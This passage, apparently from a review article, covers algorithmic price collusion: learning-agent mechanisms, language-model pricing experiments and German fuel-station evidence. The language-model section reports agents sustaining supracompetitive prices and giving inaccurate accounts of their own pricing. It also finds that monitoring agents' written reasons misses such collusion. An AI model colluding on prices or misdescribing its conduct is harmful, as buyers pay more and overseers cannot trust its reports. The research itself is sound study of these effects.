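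That rule has no randomness, so two firms that run the same program and see the same profits will make the same choices. According to Baek and colleagues, without random shocks to demand, the two programs' records match after two rounds and their prices are identical from the third. In the market above, each program would record a profit of 22.2 at a price of 3.33 and 25 at a price of 5. It would never record the 28.1 available from charging 3.75 while its rival charges 5.

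Random demand makes the two programs' price experiments less alike because it gives the programs different records. Hansen and colleagues found that long-run prices depend on how informative each experiment is relative to the noise. Prices end up above the competitive level, and can reach the monopoly price, when the experiments are informative, but are consistent with the one-shot equilibrium when noise dominates. Better information leads to a worse estimate because cleaner data make the two firms' experiments more alike, while each firm still cannot observe its rival's price or tell that price's effect from random error.

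The objection that firms would not happen to choose matching software applies more strongly to this mechanism than to Q-learning. Later work extended the result to all deterministic bandit algorithms, but only when both firms use the same one. Bichler and colleagues (2024) proved that a class of bandit algorithms that choose prices at random converges to the one-shot equilibrium instead.

However, random choices do not always break the link. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) showed in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* that agents that experiment independently can still develop correlated estimates, because each agent's profit depends on the other's price. They call this "spontaneous coupling". Their agents use Q-learning with no memory of past prices.

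In one of their examples, two firms with no costs can each charge 0.5 or 2. Total sales equal 3 minus the lower price and go entirely to the cheaper firm, or are split equally if the prices match. If both charge 2, each earns 1, and if both charge 0.5, each earns 0.625. If one charges 0.5 and the other charges 2, the cheaper firm earns 1.25 and the other earns nothing. Charging 0.5 is therefore more profitable whatever the rival does.

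Suppose both agents currently charge 2 and experiment occasionally:

1. Each agent's rare experiments with 0.5 earn 1.25, so its estimate for 0.5 slowly rises above its estimate for 2.
2. One agent switches to 0.5. The other now earns nothing at 2, its estimate for 2 drops, and it soon switches as well.
3. With both at 0.5, each earns 0.625, and the estimates for 0.5 fall quickly because both agents now use that price almost all the time.
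4. The estimates for 2 hardly change, because the agents seldom try it. They still largely reflect the period when both charged 2, so both agents go back to it and the cycle starts again.

The agents never properly learn how bad it is to charge 2 against a rival at 0.5, because they spend so little time in that situation. The underlying problem is that an agent learns less about the price it charges less often. If it picks one of its two prices at random 10% of the time, it updates its estimate of what its preferred price earns in 95% of periods, and its estimate for the other price in only 5%.

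Banchio and Mantegazza work out how much experimentation would prevent this in a related game. Two players each decide whether to put $2 into a pool, which grows by a factor g between 1 and 2 and is then split equally. Keeping the money always pays more for the individual, but both do better if both contribute. For agents that start with identical estimates, the cooperative outcome disappears once the rate of random choice reaches

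1 − √((2 − g)/g)

With g = 1.8, this comes to about 67%, whereas researchers usually set the rate at 10% or less. When the agents start with different estimates, the system is chaotic, but its average behaviour in simulations is similar.

### Learning from prices not charged

More experimentation can correct this problem, but it is expensive. An agent with enough information about demand can instead calculate, after each period, what its other prices would have earned against the price its rival actually charged. Asker and colleagues call this synchronous learning, in contrast to standard Q-learning, which is asynchronous.

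In the two-price market, the change removes the cycle. While both firms charge 2, each agent calculates that 0.5 would have earned 1.25, so it switches to 0.5. Once its rival charges 0.5, each agent calculates that 2 would have earned nothing, so its estimate for 2 falls towards zero and it never goes back to 2.

Asker and colleagues ran their simulations in a larger market. Two firms with a unit cost of 2 choose from 100 prices up to 10, and customers, who will pay up to 10, buy from the cheaper one. The spacing of the prices produces two one-shot equilibria, at about 2.03 and 2.13. When the agents gave no weight to future profits, synchronous learning led to competitive prices, while asynchronous learning could lead to prices close to the monopoly level. Banchio and Mantegazza prove the competitive result, showing that agents that update all prices at the same rate and experiment only a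 little must learn one of the two equilibrium prices, whatever their other settings.

Calculating these profits requires a correct model of demand, which the firms in the worked example lack. Asker and colleagues also studied agents whose calculations were imperfect and agents that valued future profits, because the simple result may not hold for either. A full model of demand may not always be necessary, however. Their companion paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (2022), reports that building simple economic reasoning into asynchronous algorithms significantly changed their prices.

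Linked learning also does not always arise. The memoryless agents that Calvano and colleagues tested as a check priced almost competitively. The outcome depends on the market, the learning rates and the amount of exploration, so high prices under one set of parameters do little to show how common the problem is.

Banchio and Mantegazza call spontaneous coupling a form of collusion. They argue that its results look just like those of a cartel whose members cannot observe each other well and sometimes fall into price wars. The price records do look alike, with high prices that occasionally collapse and then return, but the policies behind them are different. If a researcher stopped the learning and forced one memoryless agent to charge 0.5, its rival would keep charging 2. The undercutting agent would earn 1.25 instead of 1 for as long as it charged 0.5.

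### A learning algorithm against a fixed distribution of prices

In every case so far, at least one firm could have earned more by undercutting. Many economists worry less about such outcomes than about collusion, because a firm that notices the lost profit has a reason to replace its software. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) constructed a case of high prices in which no firm has this reason.

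The basic market has two sellers with no costs and one buyer, who buys from the cheaper seller and will pay up to 1. The one-shot equilibrium price is close to 0 and the monopoly price is 1. The first seller, the learner, installs a no-regret algorithm. Regret is the extra profit the seller would have earned by charging the best single price throughout, given what its rival charged. A no-regret algorithm guarantees that its average regret per round shrinks towards zero whatever the rival does. Many standard learning algorithms have this property.

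The second seller, the optimiser, chooses its pricing strategy knowing that it faces such an algorithm. The strategy may be as simple as drawing a price from the same distribution in every round. A seller using it does not react to its rival's prices, so it cannot threaten retaliation.

Suppose the optimiser draws its prices evenly from the range between 0 and 1. A learner that charges p makes the sale with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average, which is highest at p = 0.5. The learner therefore comes to charge about 0.5 and earns 0.25 per round. The optimiser makes a sale whenever it draws a price below 0.5, and earns 0.125 per round on average. The buyer pays 0.375 on average, whereas competition would push the price close to 0.

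The general argument has two steps. First, against any fixed distribution of prices, a no-regret algorithm must charge a best reply in almost every round. The optimiser can therefore earn a substantial profit even by drawing its prices at random from a fixed distribution, and it will earn at least as much if it optimises with any success. Second, if the optimiser earns an average of c per round, it must charge at least c/2 in at least a fraction c/2 of the rounds. The learner could then have earned an average of at least c²/8 per round by charging c/2 throughout. Since it has almost no regret, it must earn about that much or more, so both sellers benefit from the high prices.

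These guarantees are numerically weak. For random pricing, the proof guarantees the optimiser only about 1% of the monopoly revenue. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues therefore computed the best fixed distribution for markets with up to 200 possible prices, and found that the buyer pays about 0.74 on average under it.

A version with continuous prices shows where this figure comes from. The optimiser draws its price at random so that the chance of a price above p is 0.37/p, for every p between 0.37 and 1. The learner then earns 0.37 per round at any price in that range. A tiny adjustment to the distribution makes a price just below 1 the learner's best choice. The optimiser undercuts that price about 63% of the time and also earns 0.37 per round, so their combined revenue is 0.74.

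Neither seller can gain much by switching to another algorithm if the learner's algorithm meets a stricter condition called no swap regret. This condition means that the learner also could not have gained by replacing one of its prices with another every time it charged that price. The sellers' choices of algorithm then form an approximate equilibrium, with high prices but no threats and no failure to optimise.

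Something resembling a threat may still be at work. If the optimiser undercut the learner in every round, it would win more sales at first, but the learner's algorithm would then lower its prices too. This makes lasting undercutting unattractive, much as a threat would. But the algorithm reacts to a rival's low prices as it would to any other fall in demand, and a seller that never reacted to such falls would be pricing badly.

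The result also depends on the two sellers behaving differently. If both use algorithms with no swap regret, prices converge to the competitive level, and Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove the same for many common no-regret algorithms. In their model, the buyer never leaves the market, however high the price. They extend the main result to a market in which the higher-priced seller keeps some customers, but total demand is still fixed, and the extension holds only if customers are sensitive enough to price differences.

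### The dispute over the word "collusion"

Harrington, like Calvano and colleagues, reserves the word "collusion" for high prices that a reward-punishment scheme sustains, partly because such prices can last even among firms that optimise well. By this definition, high prices that result from misspecified estimation, matching bandit algorithms or spontaneous coupling are failures to optimise rather than collusion.

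Arunachaleswaran and colleagues reply that the distinction between threats and mistakes leaves out their case, which involves neither, and suggest widening the definition of collusion to cover it. A ban on algorithms that contain threats would not prevent the high prices in their case. Banchio and Mantegazza also put more weight on the outcome than on how the agents reach it. Taken to its conclusion, this approach would mean judging pricing software by the harm to buyers, who pay the same whether high prices result from threats or mistakes.

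Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, accepts that the prices in the disputed case are not competitive but denies that they are collusive. In his view, collusion "fundamentally requires both players to be complicit", and here only the optimiser behaves non-competitively. The learner finds the most profitable price, as any good pricing algorithm should when demand is stable. Hartline adds that a firm must always have some reasonable non-collusive strategy, and it is hard to see what that would be if the learner's algorithm counted as collusive.

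Hartline also rejects the claim that the optimiser's behaviour is merely reasonable. The optimiser departs from one-shot equilibrium pricing to influence how its rival learns. He argues that this kind of planning across rounds must be restrained for prices to be competitive, whether or not it involves threats.

His argument doesn't excuse the firms in the worked example. Each faces a rival that charges a constant 5, and neither finds the better price of 3.75, so both fall short of what he expects of a good algorithm. It is less clear whether that makes them complicit, since neither intends to keep prices high and each would earn more by correcting its own estimate.

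A definition based only on harm avoids these questions but is too broad, since it would include Harrington's price-floor example and a seller that has simply misjudged its customers. A firm also couldn't use it to work out what to change, whereas the mechanisms point to specific changes, such as including the rival's price in the demand estimate, continuing to experiment independently, or calculating what other prices would have earned.

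The stricter definition of "collusion" is therefore better, provided that nobody takes the absence of collusion in this sense as proof that a market is competitive. Hartline wants regulation to cover both sellers who price naively and sellers who manipulate the market, and he warns that a regulator may struggle to tell them apart.

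## Pricing agents built on language models

The agents discussed so far learned about pricing only from the market they were in. A large language model starts with some knowledge of pricing. Developers train it on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next, then train it further to follow instructions. The text includes textbook accounts of competition, so the model can suggest a plausible price before it has sold anything.

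*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) lists Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu among recent adopters of generative AI pricing tools. The paper's experiments began in late 2023, and many later researchers have used the same design.

### From a prompt to a price

The model itself does not change during an experiment. In every period, a small program sends it a text, called the prompt, and reads a price from the reply. The prompt that Fish and colleagues used contains:

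- the goal of maximising profit in the long run;
- the cost of each unit and the most that any customer would pay;
- a table of the last 100 periods, with both firms' prices and the agent's own sales and profits;
- the agent's notes from the previous period, divided into plans and insights;
- a request to comment on the data, rewrite the notes and choose a price.

The model keeps no memory between requests, so an agent can use its past experience only through the table and the notes. In a test with a single seller, GPT-4 agents found the monopoly price in all 12 runs when they kept their notes, but in only 6 of 12 when the researchers erased the notes after each period.

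In the main experiment, two agents set prices for 300 periods in the standard two-firm market. They did not see the demand formula, could not exchange messages, and were not told whether the rival was a computer program. Nothing in the prompt suggested colluding or retaliating.

### Two wordings of the same goal

Fish and colleagues tested five models, each as the only seller, and chose GPT-4 because it was the only one that reliably found the monopoly price. They then compared two prompts that differed only in the last lines of the opening paragraph. The first, called the profit prompt below, repeated the importance of profit and added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". The second, called the undercutting prompt, encouraged risky experiments and included the statement that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

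Each prompt had 21 runs, and both led to prices above the competitive level over the last 50 periods. With the undercutting prompt, the average price was 1.69 and the profit gain was about 0.55. The profit prompt led to significantly higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits close to the monopoly level. The undercutting prompt gave its agents no new information about demand. The researchers asked agents 20 times under each prompt whether a lower price typically sells more, and the answer was always yes.

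When the two firms used different prompts, both still charged prices above the competitive level. The agent with the undercutting prompt charged less and earned more, so in this pairing the wording that supported high prices helped the rival more than the firm using it.

Fish and colleagues added an instruction to the undercutting prompt telling the agents to prefer early profits to later ones, but this made almost no difference to the average price, which stayed at 1.69. An impatient firm should have less reason to keep its price high, yet these agents wrote about price wars more often than before. The researchers speculate that mentioning the future, even to play it down, made it more prominent.

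The GPT-4 results are now mainly of historical interest. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the profit prompt. The average price was 1.79, still above the competitive level, and the average profit gain was about 0.43. If both firms had charged 1.79 in every run, the profit gain would have been about 0.89, so prices must have varied widely between runs or between the two firms.

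### Other models and other designs

Garra repeated the two-prompt comparison with DeepSeek-V3.1 and reproduced only part of the result. The profit prompt again led to higher prices than the undercutting prompt, and 76% of its runs ended above the one-shot equilibrium price. Only 29% of runs with the undercutting prompt did, and their average price was below the equilibrium price, so the finding that both prompts raise prices was not reproduced.

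Lee and Park (2026) found even larger differences between models in *Faithful yet Collusive*. They tested nine models in the same market, using their own prompts. With two firms, the average profit gain was 0.98 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.56 for GPT-5 and 0.37 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Five of the six smaller open models had negative profit gains. Llama-3.1 8B averaged −2.20, so its firms lost money and must often have charged less than cost, which is a sign of poor pricing rather than healthy competition. This is why the single-seller test matters, which Fish and colleagues and Garra used to choose models that could price competently.

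Adding a third firm reduced the profit gains of the three commercial models to 0.36, 0.27 and 0.19. Each figure is the average of only six runs, which varied widely, so the ranking of the models is uncertain.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* reports experiments with DeepSeek-R1 in which the two firms' agents differed in some way:

| Agents in the market | Average price above the competitive level |
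|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning agent | 2% to 8% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |

Two short-sighted DeepSeek agents priced competitively, whereas the GPT-4 agents that Fish and colleagues told to prefer early profits did not. The instructions differed as well as the models. The DeepSeek agents had to maximise profit over a specified horizon, which is a stronger instruction than a general preference for early profits. With more patient agents, the increase was 36% for three firms, 11% for four and 3% for five.

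How a firm connects a language model to the market can matter as much as which model it uses. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) used a market with identical products, where the cheaper firm gets all the customers and most standard learning algorithms end up near the competitive price. Language-model agents that set a new price every period from a full record of both firms' prices could still keep prices high. Other agents saw only a summary of past results and updated their pricing every 25 periods, choosing a probability for each possible price instead of a single price. When two of these agents competed, prices moved towards the competitive level.

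The two designs differ in several ways, so comparing them cannot isolate one cause. The comparison does show that an auditor who only reads the prompt and identifies the model may miss what determines the price. A firm might choose less frequent updates just to make fewer paid requests to the model.

A regulator could not rely on prompt warnings alone to prevent collusion, and changing what the agents earn looks more promising. In Garra's experiments, a warning reduced supracompetitive pricing but did not eliminate it. Deducting expected damages from the agents' profits worked better, bringing prices close to the one-shot equilibrium. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* finds that GPT-5-mini agents also respond to instructions to avoid collusion. In *Institutional AI* (2026), where firms choose quantities instead of prices, outside enforcement reduced collusion but a prohibition in the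 prompt did not.

### Markets that mix models

Competing firms may buy pricing tools that run on different models. Lee studied this case in September 2026 with the cheapest model from each of four providers: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. Each market had four firms, which set prices for 200 periods using a shortened version of the profit prompt. With four firms, the one-shot equilibrium price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. Lee ran every market 20 times and counted a run as settled if prices had almost stopped changing by the end.

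| Firms in the market | Average price | Profit gain | Settled runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | 19 |
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 14 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 16 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 2.06 | 0.35 | 1 |
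| Two Claude, two GPT | 1.55 | −0.04 | 3 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | 1.55 | −0.11 | 2 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 5 |

Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. The average profit gain was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The GPT markets had low profits because most of their prices drifted far above the monopoly level, which hurts buyers as well as firms.

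Most agents started with high prices, so no firm had to lead prices up from the competitive level. Every Gemini agent opened at 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50, while DeepSeek agents opened at 2.74 on average and GPT agents at 1.87. Prices then usually fell for about 30 periods, after which the Gemini and Claude agents made few changes. Prices tended to settle higher in markets with two Gemini firms, so Lee describes Gemini as the anchor.

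Gemini kept prices high but did not earn the most. In the market with two Gemini and two DeepSeek firms, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. This small difference gave the DeepSeek firms a profit gain of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for the Gemini firms. Across all the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. A regulator looking for the firm that kept prices high could therefore pick Gemini, which gained the least of the three models that settled.

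The profit ranking is better supported than the effects of particular mixtures. None of the differences between a two-model market and its single-model counterparts remained significant after Lee corrected the main test for multiple comparisons. The models change quickly, and Lee does not expect the ranking to last.

### Learning time and similar agents

The objection that learning takes too long largely does not apply to language-model agents. At one price change an hour, the 300 periods in Fish and colleagues' experiments would take twelve and a half days, compared with about 97 years for the Q-learning agents. A firm that uses language-model agents also avoids a long phase of random prices.

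The objection about matching software is weaker too, because two firms can easily buy access to the same language model. Agents built on the same model can also price very similarly. All 220 Gemini agents in Lee's study opened at exactly 3.00, and in 4 of the 20 markets with only Gemini firms, the agents also settled at that price.

Agents can collude without being similar, however. The mixture of Gemini and Claude had the highest profit gain of all, and *Institutional AI* found that pairs of models from different providers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. Prices were low when language models competed with Q-learning agents, which suggests that two very different methods may have more trouble coordinating than two language models do.

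### What the agents write about their prices

A language-model agent produces an explanation with every price, unlike a table of numbers. Fish and colleagues searched all 88,419 sentences in their GPT-4 agents' plans for mentions of price wars. They found only 239, of which 221 were about avoiding one, and these came more often from agents with the profit prompt. This fits the theory that the threat of retaliation keeps prices high, but a sentence in a plan may have no effect on the price.

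To test whether the content of an agent's notes affects its prices, the researchers returned to early periods of finished runs, replaced the agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, erased its insights, and asked for a new price. The price rose by 0.039 on average, about 9% of the distance between the one-shot equilibrium and the monopoly price. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. Erasing the insights may also have affected prices, but the researchers did this in both tests, so it cannot explain why prices moved in opposite directions. The content of the notes therefore influences prices, although the effect is modest.

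There is less evidence that the agents punish price cuts. Fish and colleagues found that when a rival's price was 0.10 lower, an agent with the profit prompt charged about 0.01 less in the next period, and the effect faded over later periods. A response of this size would cost a firm that undercut the monopoly price about 0.03 afterwards, less than the 0.074 it could gain from the cut. The estimate comes from ordinary play, so the agents might react more strongly to a large cut. Fish and colleagues call their result algorithmic collusion in a broad sense that does not require punishment.

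Lee's agents were also slow to retaliate. When a rival undercut them after the first 30 periods, Gemini agents lowered their own price in the next period only 22% of the time, and Claude agents only 18%. These figures include undercuts of a single cent, which may not be worth answering. Still, many of the high prices may have persisted because the agents had stopped looking for better ones.

The agents' explanations of their pricing can be wrong. In the four Gemini markets that settled at 3.00, the agents described a stable cooperative equilibrium that no firm had reason to leave. But each firm was earning less than half the competitive profit. A firm that cut its price to 1.80 while the others stayed at 3.00 would have earned about 16 times as much in that period.

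The words in an agent's notes are also a poor guide to its prices. DeepSeek agents mentioned price wars in 53% of their notes and Claude agents in 4%, yet prices were much higher in the Claude markets. Asking the model directly is no more reliable. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether its pricing help would lead to collusion with other sellers, the reply was no.

Lee and Park compared the agents' written reasons with their prices more systematically. In their markets with three firms, they recorded which rivals each agent mentioned and tested whether each firm's past prices helped predict the others' next prices. For GPT-5, the mentions usually matched the links between prices. The agents mentioned both rivals, and all three firms' prices were linked, but the prices were still supracompetitive. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents also mentioned both rivals, but their prices showed few such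 links, even though their cooperative language fitted how they priced.

Lee and Park conclude that monitoring the written reasons cannot be the only safeguard. Their GPT-5 result supports this, since an agent can accurately report what influences its price and still not price competitively. The Claude result is harder to interpret because a statistical test of this kind can detect a link only when prices change. Agents that would respond to a rival's price cut may therefore appear unconnected because no agent cuts its price.

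## Pricing software and margins at fuel stations

The evidence so far comes from simulations and laboratory experiments, in which the researcher knows who or what sets each price. Firms in real markets rarely disclose their pricing software, and nobody can rerun a market without the software. Field evidence is therefore still scarce, as noted in *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026), a study of bidding software in electricity markets.

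*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), the main field study, examined German fuel stations. It found that margins (price minus taxes and the wholesale cost of fuel) rose after stations adopted pricing software, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software.

This pattern would be expected if pricing programs reduce competition when rival stations both use them. But the researchers could not observe which stations used the software, so they had to infer its use from prices too.

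### The price records

Since August 2013, German fuel stations have had to report every price change in real time to a public body, the Market Transparency Unit for Fuels. Websites, apps and car navigation systems pass the prices on to drivers. The authorities introduced the system partly because they were worried about tacit collusion, but the records also let each station watch its rivals closely. Clark and Ershov (2023) point out that pricing software can train on these records in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, their summary of a study they co-wrote under the same title.

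In a December 2020 draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues used the prices of every fuel station in Germany from January 2016 to December 2018. Trade publications suggest that pricing software based on machine learning became widely available there in 2017.

One supplier was the Danish company a2i Systems. Its program, Pricecast Fuel, trains on a station's past sales, its competitors' prices and conditions such as the weather. It sets prices to maximise the station's profit and uses the resulting sales to update itself. An earlier draft by Assad and colleagues, from July 2020, describes the program in detail because a2i had been open about how it works. Other companies, such as Kalibrate in Britain, sold similar products.

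### Which stations adopted the software

No public list shows which stations bought pricing software or when. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets*, give this as a key reason why nobody had yet linked such software to higher prices in a real market. They therefore looked for sudden, lasting changes (structural breaks) in how a station set its prices.

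Suppose a station changed its price about four times a day until June 2017 and about nine times a day afterwards. For each week in a long window, the researchers tested how strongly the station's behaviour before that week differed from its behaviour after it. The strongest result would come from a week in June 2017, which is therefore the best candidate for when the station's behaviour changed.

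A break in one kind of behaviour could have many causes, such as a new manager. The researchers therefore looked at several kinds that software should change. According to Clark and Ershov, the final version of the study uses four:

- the number of price changes per day;
- the speed of response to a competitor's price change;
- the response to changes in the price of crude oil;
- the response to changes in the local weather.

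The researchers counted a station as an adopter if its best-candidate breaks in at least two of these measures fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified. Some matches will be coincidences, because every station has a week with the strongest result, even if little changed. The best evidence against coincidence is that most breaks fell in the summer of 2017, when the software was reaching the market.

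The choice of behaviours still greatly affects which stations count as adopters. The 2020 drafts used the average size of price changes instead of the responses to oil prices and weather, and counted about 30% of stations as adopters. Switching to the final list must have reclassified at least a tenth of all stations.

### Why the headquarters' decision matters

Even with a correct list of adopters, comparing their margins with those of other stations could mislead. A station with a capable manager might be more likely both to buy software and to raise its margin even without the software. A station might also buy software because local conditions were changing.

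The researchers therefore used an instrument, a factor that affects whether a station adopts the software but is not otherwise connected to its margin. Their instrument was the brand headquarters' decision about the software. A brand that supports new technology can subsidise it or train its stations to use it, as fuel brands did with electronic payments. Headquarters decides for the whole brand, so its decision should not depend on any one station's manager or local market.

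The headquarters' decisions were not public either, so the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as a proxy. If most of a brand's stations show breaks at about the same time, the headquarters probably supported the change. The method then estimates the software's effect only from the part of adoption that this share predicts.

This works only if the headquarters did nothing else that raised margins at the same time. A brand that introduced software while also telling its stations to stop competing on price would violate that assumption. As a check, the researchers used the availability and quality of local broadband as an alternative instrument, since most of this software runs over the internet. In the December 2020 draft, the results were qualitatively similar and somewhat larger.

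### How much margins rose

According to Clark and Ershov, adopting pricing software raised margins by about 15% on average in the final study. Margins rose only at stations with competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins were almost 40% higher when all the stations had adopted the software than when none had, and they did not rise when only some had.

The estimates changed between versions, so readers may see different figures. The second column of the table covers adopting stations in general, except for the Queen's University figure, which is for markets with competitors.

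| Version | Average rise after adoption | Rise when every station in a small market adopts |
|---|---|---|
| Draft of July 2020 | 12% | nearly 30% (two stations) |
| Queen's University working paper, 2020 | 9% | 28% (two stations) |
| Draft of December 2020 | 9% | 38% (two stations) |
| Final version, as Clark and Ershov summarise it | 15% | almost 40% (two or three stations) |

The widely repeated 28% comes from the working paper that Assad and her co-authors issued through Queen's University, though the survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* attributes it to the 2024 article. A description of Ershov's July 2024 talk, published by MSI (2024), gives 30% for markets with two or three stations. The pattern is the same in all the versions, so it is safer to rely on than any single percentage.

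The estimates in cents are more stable than the percentages. For two-station markets in which both stations adopted pricing software, the July 2020 draft reports a margin increase of 3.4 cents per litre and the December draft reports 3.2 cents. Combined with the percentages, these figures imply a starting margin of about 11 cents in the July draft and about 8 cents in the December draft. The percentage therefore rose mainly because the December draft divides a similar increase by a smaller starting margin.

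Drivers in these markets paid about 4 cents more per litre, or €2 more for 50 litres. The average effect across all adopters with competitors was smaller, at 0.9 cents per litre, as expected if many of them faced rivals without software.

In both drafts, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software. Assad and colleagues argue that software would need time to learn not to undercut, whereas software that simply priced badly would have raised margins at once. They see the delay as consistent with the simulations of Calvano and colleagues.

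The comparison is loose, since the Q-learning agents would have needed about 97 years at one price change an hour. Commercial software has a head start because it trains on historical data, but a delay could also have other causes. For example, managers may have taken time to trust the software to set prices unsupervised. For a pair of stations that adopted in mid-2017, a one-year delay also leaves only about six months of higher margins before the December draft's data end.

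### From higher margins to softer competition

Software could raise a station's margin without affecting competition, for example by predicting busy hours more accurately. The case for softer competition has five steps:

1. The stations identified as adopters did start using pricing software at about the estimated dates.
2. The software raised margins, rather than something else that happened at the same time.
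3. Software that only made a station better at predicting demand or following wholesale prices would also help a station without competitors, or the only adopter in a two-station market.
4. Margins did not rise in either of those cases.
5. The increase must therefore come from how competing stations' programs affect each other's prices.

Random errors in the list of adopters or their adoption dates would make adopters and other stations look more alike in a simple comparison. When the researcher uses an instrument, the same errors can exaggerate the difference, because the method divides the instrument's effect on margins by its effect on measured adoption, which the errors shrink. The size of the increase in margins is therefore less certain than its direction.

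A systematic error would be more serious. If one station adopts software and changes its price more often, a human manager across the road may respond by changing prices more often too, and the test could count both stations as adopters. Assad and colleagues answer in the July 2020 draft that they found only one adopter in a large share of two-station markets, which would be unlikely if software at one station regularly triggered breaks at the other. The error is therefore less likely to explain the whole result, though it may still affect some pairs.

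The study controls for permanent differences between stations, nationwide changes and local demographics. To explain the results, some other change would have to have raised margins where all the stations adopted the software, but not where only one did or where a station had no competitors. A general rise in costs would not fit this pattern, but a brand-wide change in pricing policy might if it took effect only where the rival brand made a similar change.

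Fuel margins can move this much for other reasons. A German regulation that took effect on 1 April 2026 replaced the usual seven or eight daily price peaks with a single one at noon. ZEW's *The 12 O'Clock Fuel Regulation* (2026), a summary of research on about 15,000 stations, reports that petrol margins rose by about 6 cents per litre, nearly twice the increase in the two-station markets. The rise was largest at small chains and independent stations, and was larger in southern Germany than elsewhere. The study compares only the two weeks before the change with the two weeks after, during a period of volatile oil prices, so it is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the software study. But it shows that one event can affect some local markets much more than others, and a nationwide adjustment would not remove that difference.

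Better prediction of demand alone does not seem to have raised margins. The main evidence comes from stations without competitors. In the December 2020 draft, the software changed how these stations priced, and their highest prices fell after adoption, but their average margin showed no statistically significant change.

The evidence from two-station markets with one adopter is less clear. The estimate averages both stations' margins, so a gain of 1 cent at the adopting station would appear as only half a cent. Better prediction may also help a station more if its customers can easily go elsewhere. But it could explain the results only if almost all of its benefit appeared when the rival had the same ability, and it is hard to see why that would happen.

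**A shared software supplier.** If competition did soften, the reason may be that the stations in a market used a common pricing algorithm instead of independent programs. That could also explain why margins in Germany rose only when both stations had adopted pricing software.

*Third Party Pricing Algorithms and the Intensity of Competition* (Harrington, 2020) models an outside developer that designs software to adjust prices to rapid changes in demand. In the model, competition weakens even if only one firm adopts the software, and weakens further as more firms do. The German study found no increase in margins when only one station had adopted, which is some evidence against this version of the explanation. This result does not rule out software that combines information from both stations, because such software could not do so until both had bought it.

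Clark and Ershov acknowledge that they cannot see which algorithm each station chose. They recommend that competition authorities take a census of fuel-pricing software, partly to find out whether margins rise when competitors use the same program or when they use different ones. Until someone does this, the German results are good evidence that software softened competition in some markets, but not that independent agents learned to do it by themselves.

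### How the stations responded to each other

Tacit collusion also requires a reward-punishment scheme, so the researchers examined how stations reacted to each other after both had adopted pricing software. A station became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately with a cut of its own, but no more likely to respond to a price rise. The station with the higher price also became less likely to undercut the other.

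A firm can discourage a rival's price cuts by matching them immediately, without going any lower. In the two-firm market described at the start, a firm that cuts its price from 1.925 to 1.66 earns 0.412 while its rival's price stays the same. If the rival matches the cut at once, the firm earns only about 0.29, less than the 0.337 it earned before. Assad and colleagues conclude that the programs learned that undercutting is unprofitable because the rival always follows.

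Part of this finding arises because the researchers identified adopters partly by how fast they responded to competitors' price changes, so the stations on the list will tend to respond faster. That cannot explain why responses changed for price cuts but not for rises, so this difference is the more informative result.

Firms also match price cuts in competitive markets, because lowering the price is often the best response to a rival's cut. Shell had introduced a price-matching guarantee in Germany in 2015, two years before the software became widespread. A programmer could also have written a matching rule into the software, rather than the software learning it. Clark and Ershov describe the behaviour as only somewhat analogous to a punishment strategy. The forced-deviation test used in the simulations could settle the question, but researchers cannot make a real station cut its price and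 then read its rival's policy.

Fuel prices in Perth, Australia, provide much clearer evidence of coordination. *Learning to Coordinate* (Byrne and de Roos, 2019) studies how BP, the market leader, changed its prices in ways its rivals could observe and follow. The retailers gradually settled on a common pattern, and their margins rose. Researchers can see from such records which firm moved first, which followed and how the pattern developed.

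The German records do not show a comparable leader. If adopters had coordinated as the retailers in Perth did, they should have become more likely to follow price rises, but they did not. Assad and colleagues note that the increase in German margins is similar in size to those found in earlier studies of coordination among fuel retailers, including the Perth study. That makes coordination plausible, but a similar increase can have a different cause.

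Assad and colleagues also state that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the software companies or fuel brands they name.

### Inquiries and lawsuits over fuel-pricing software

Price data alone cannot show which algorithm a station was running, whether a person overrode it, what it had learned or why it raised a price. Two programs that learned to match each other's price cuts could produce the same record as two that followed a written rule. An authority that can demand internal documents has a better chance of finding out.

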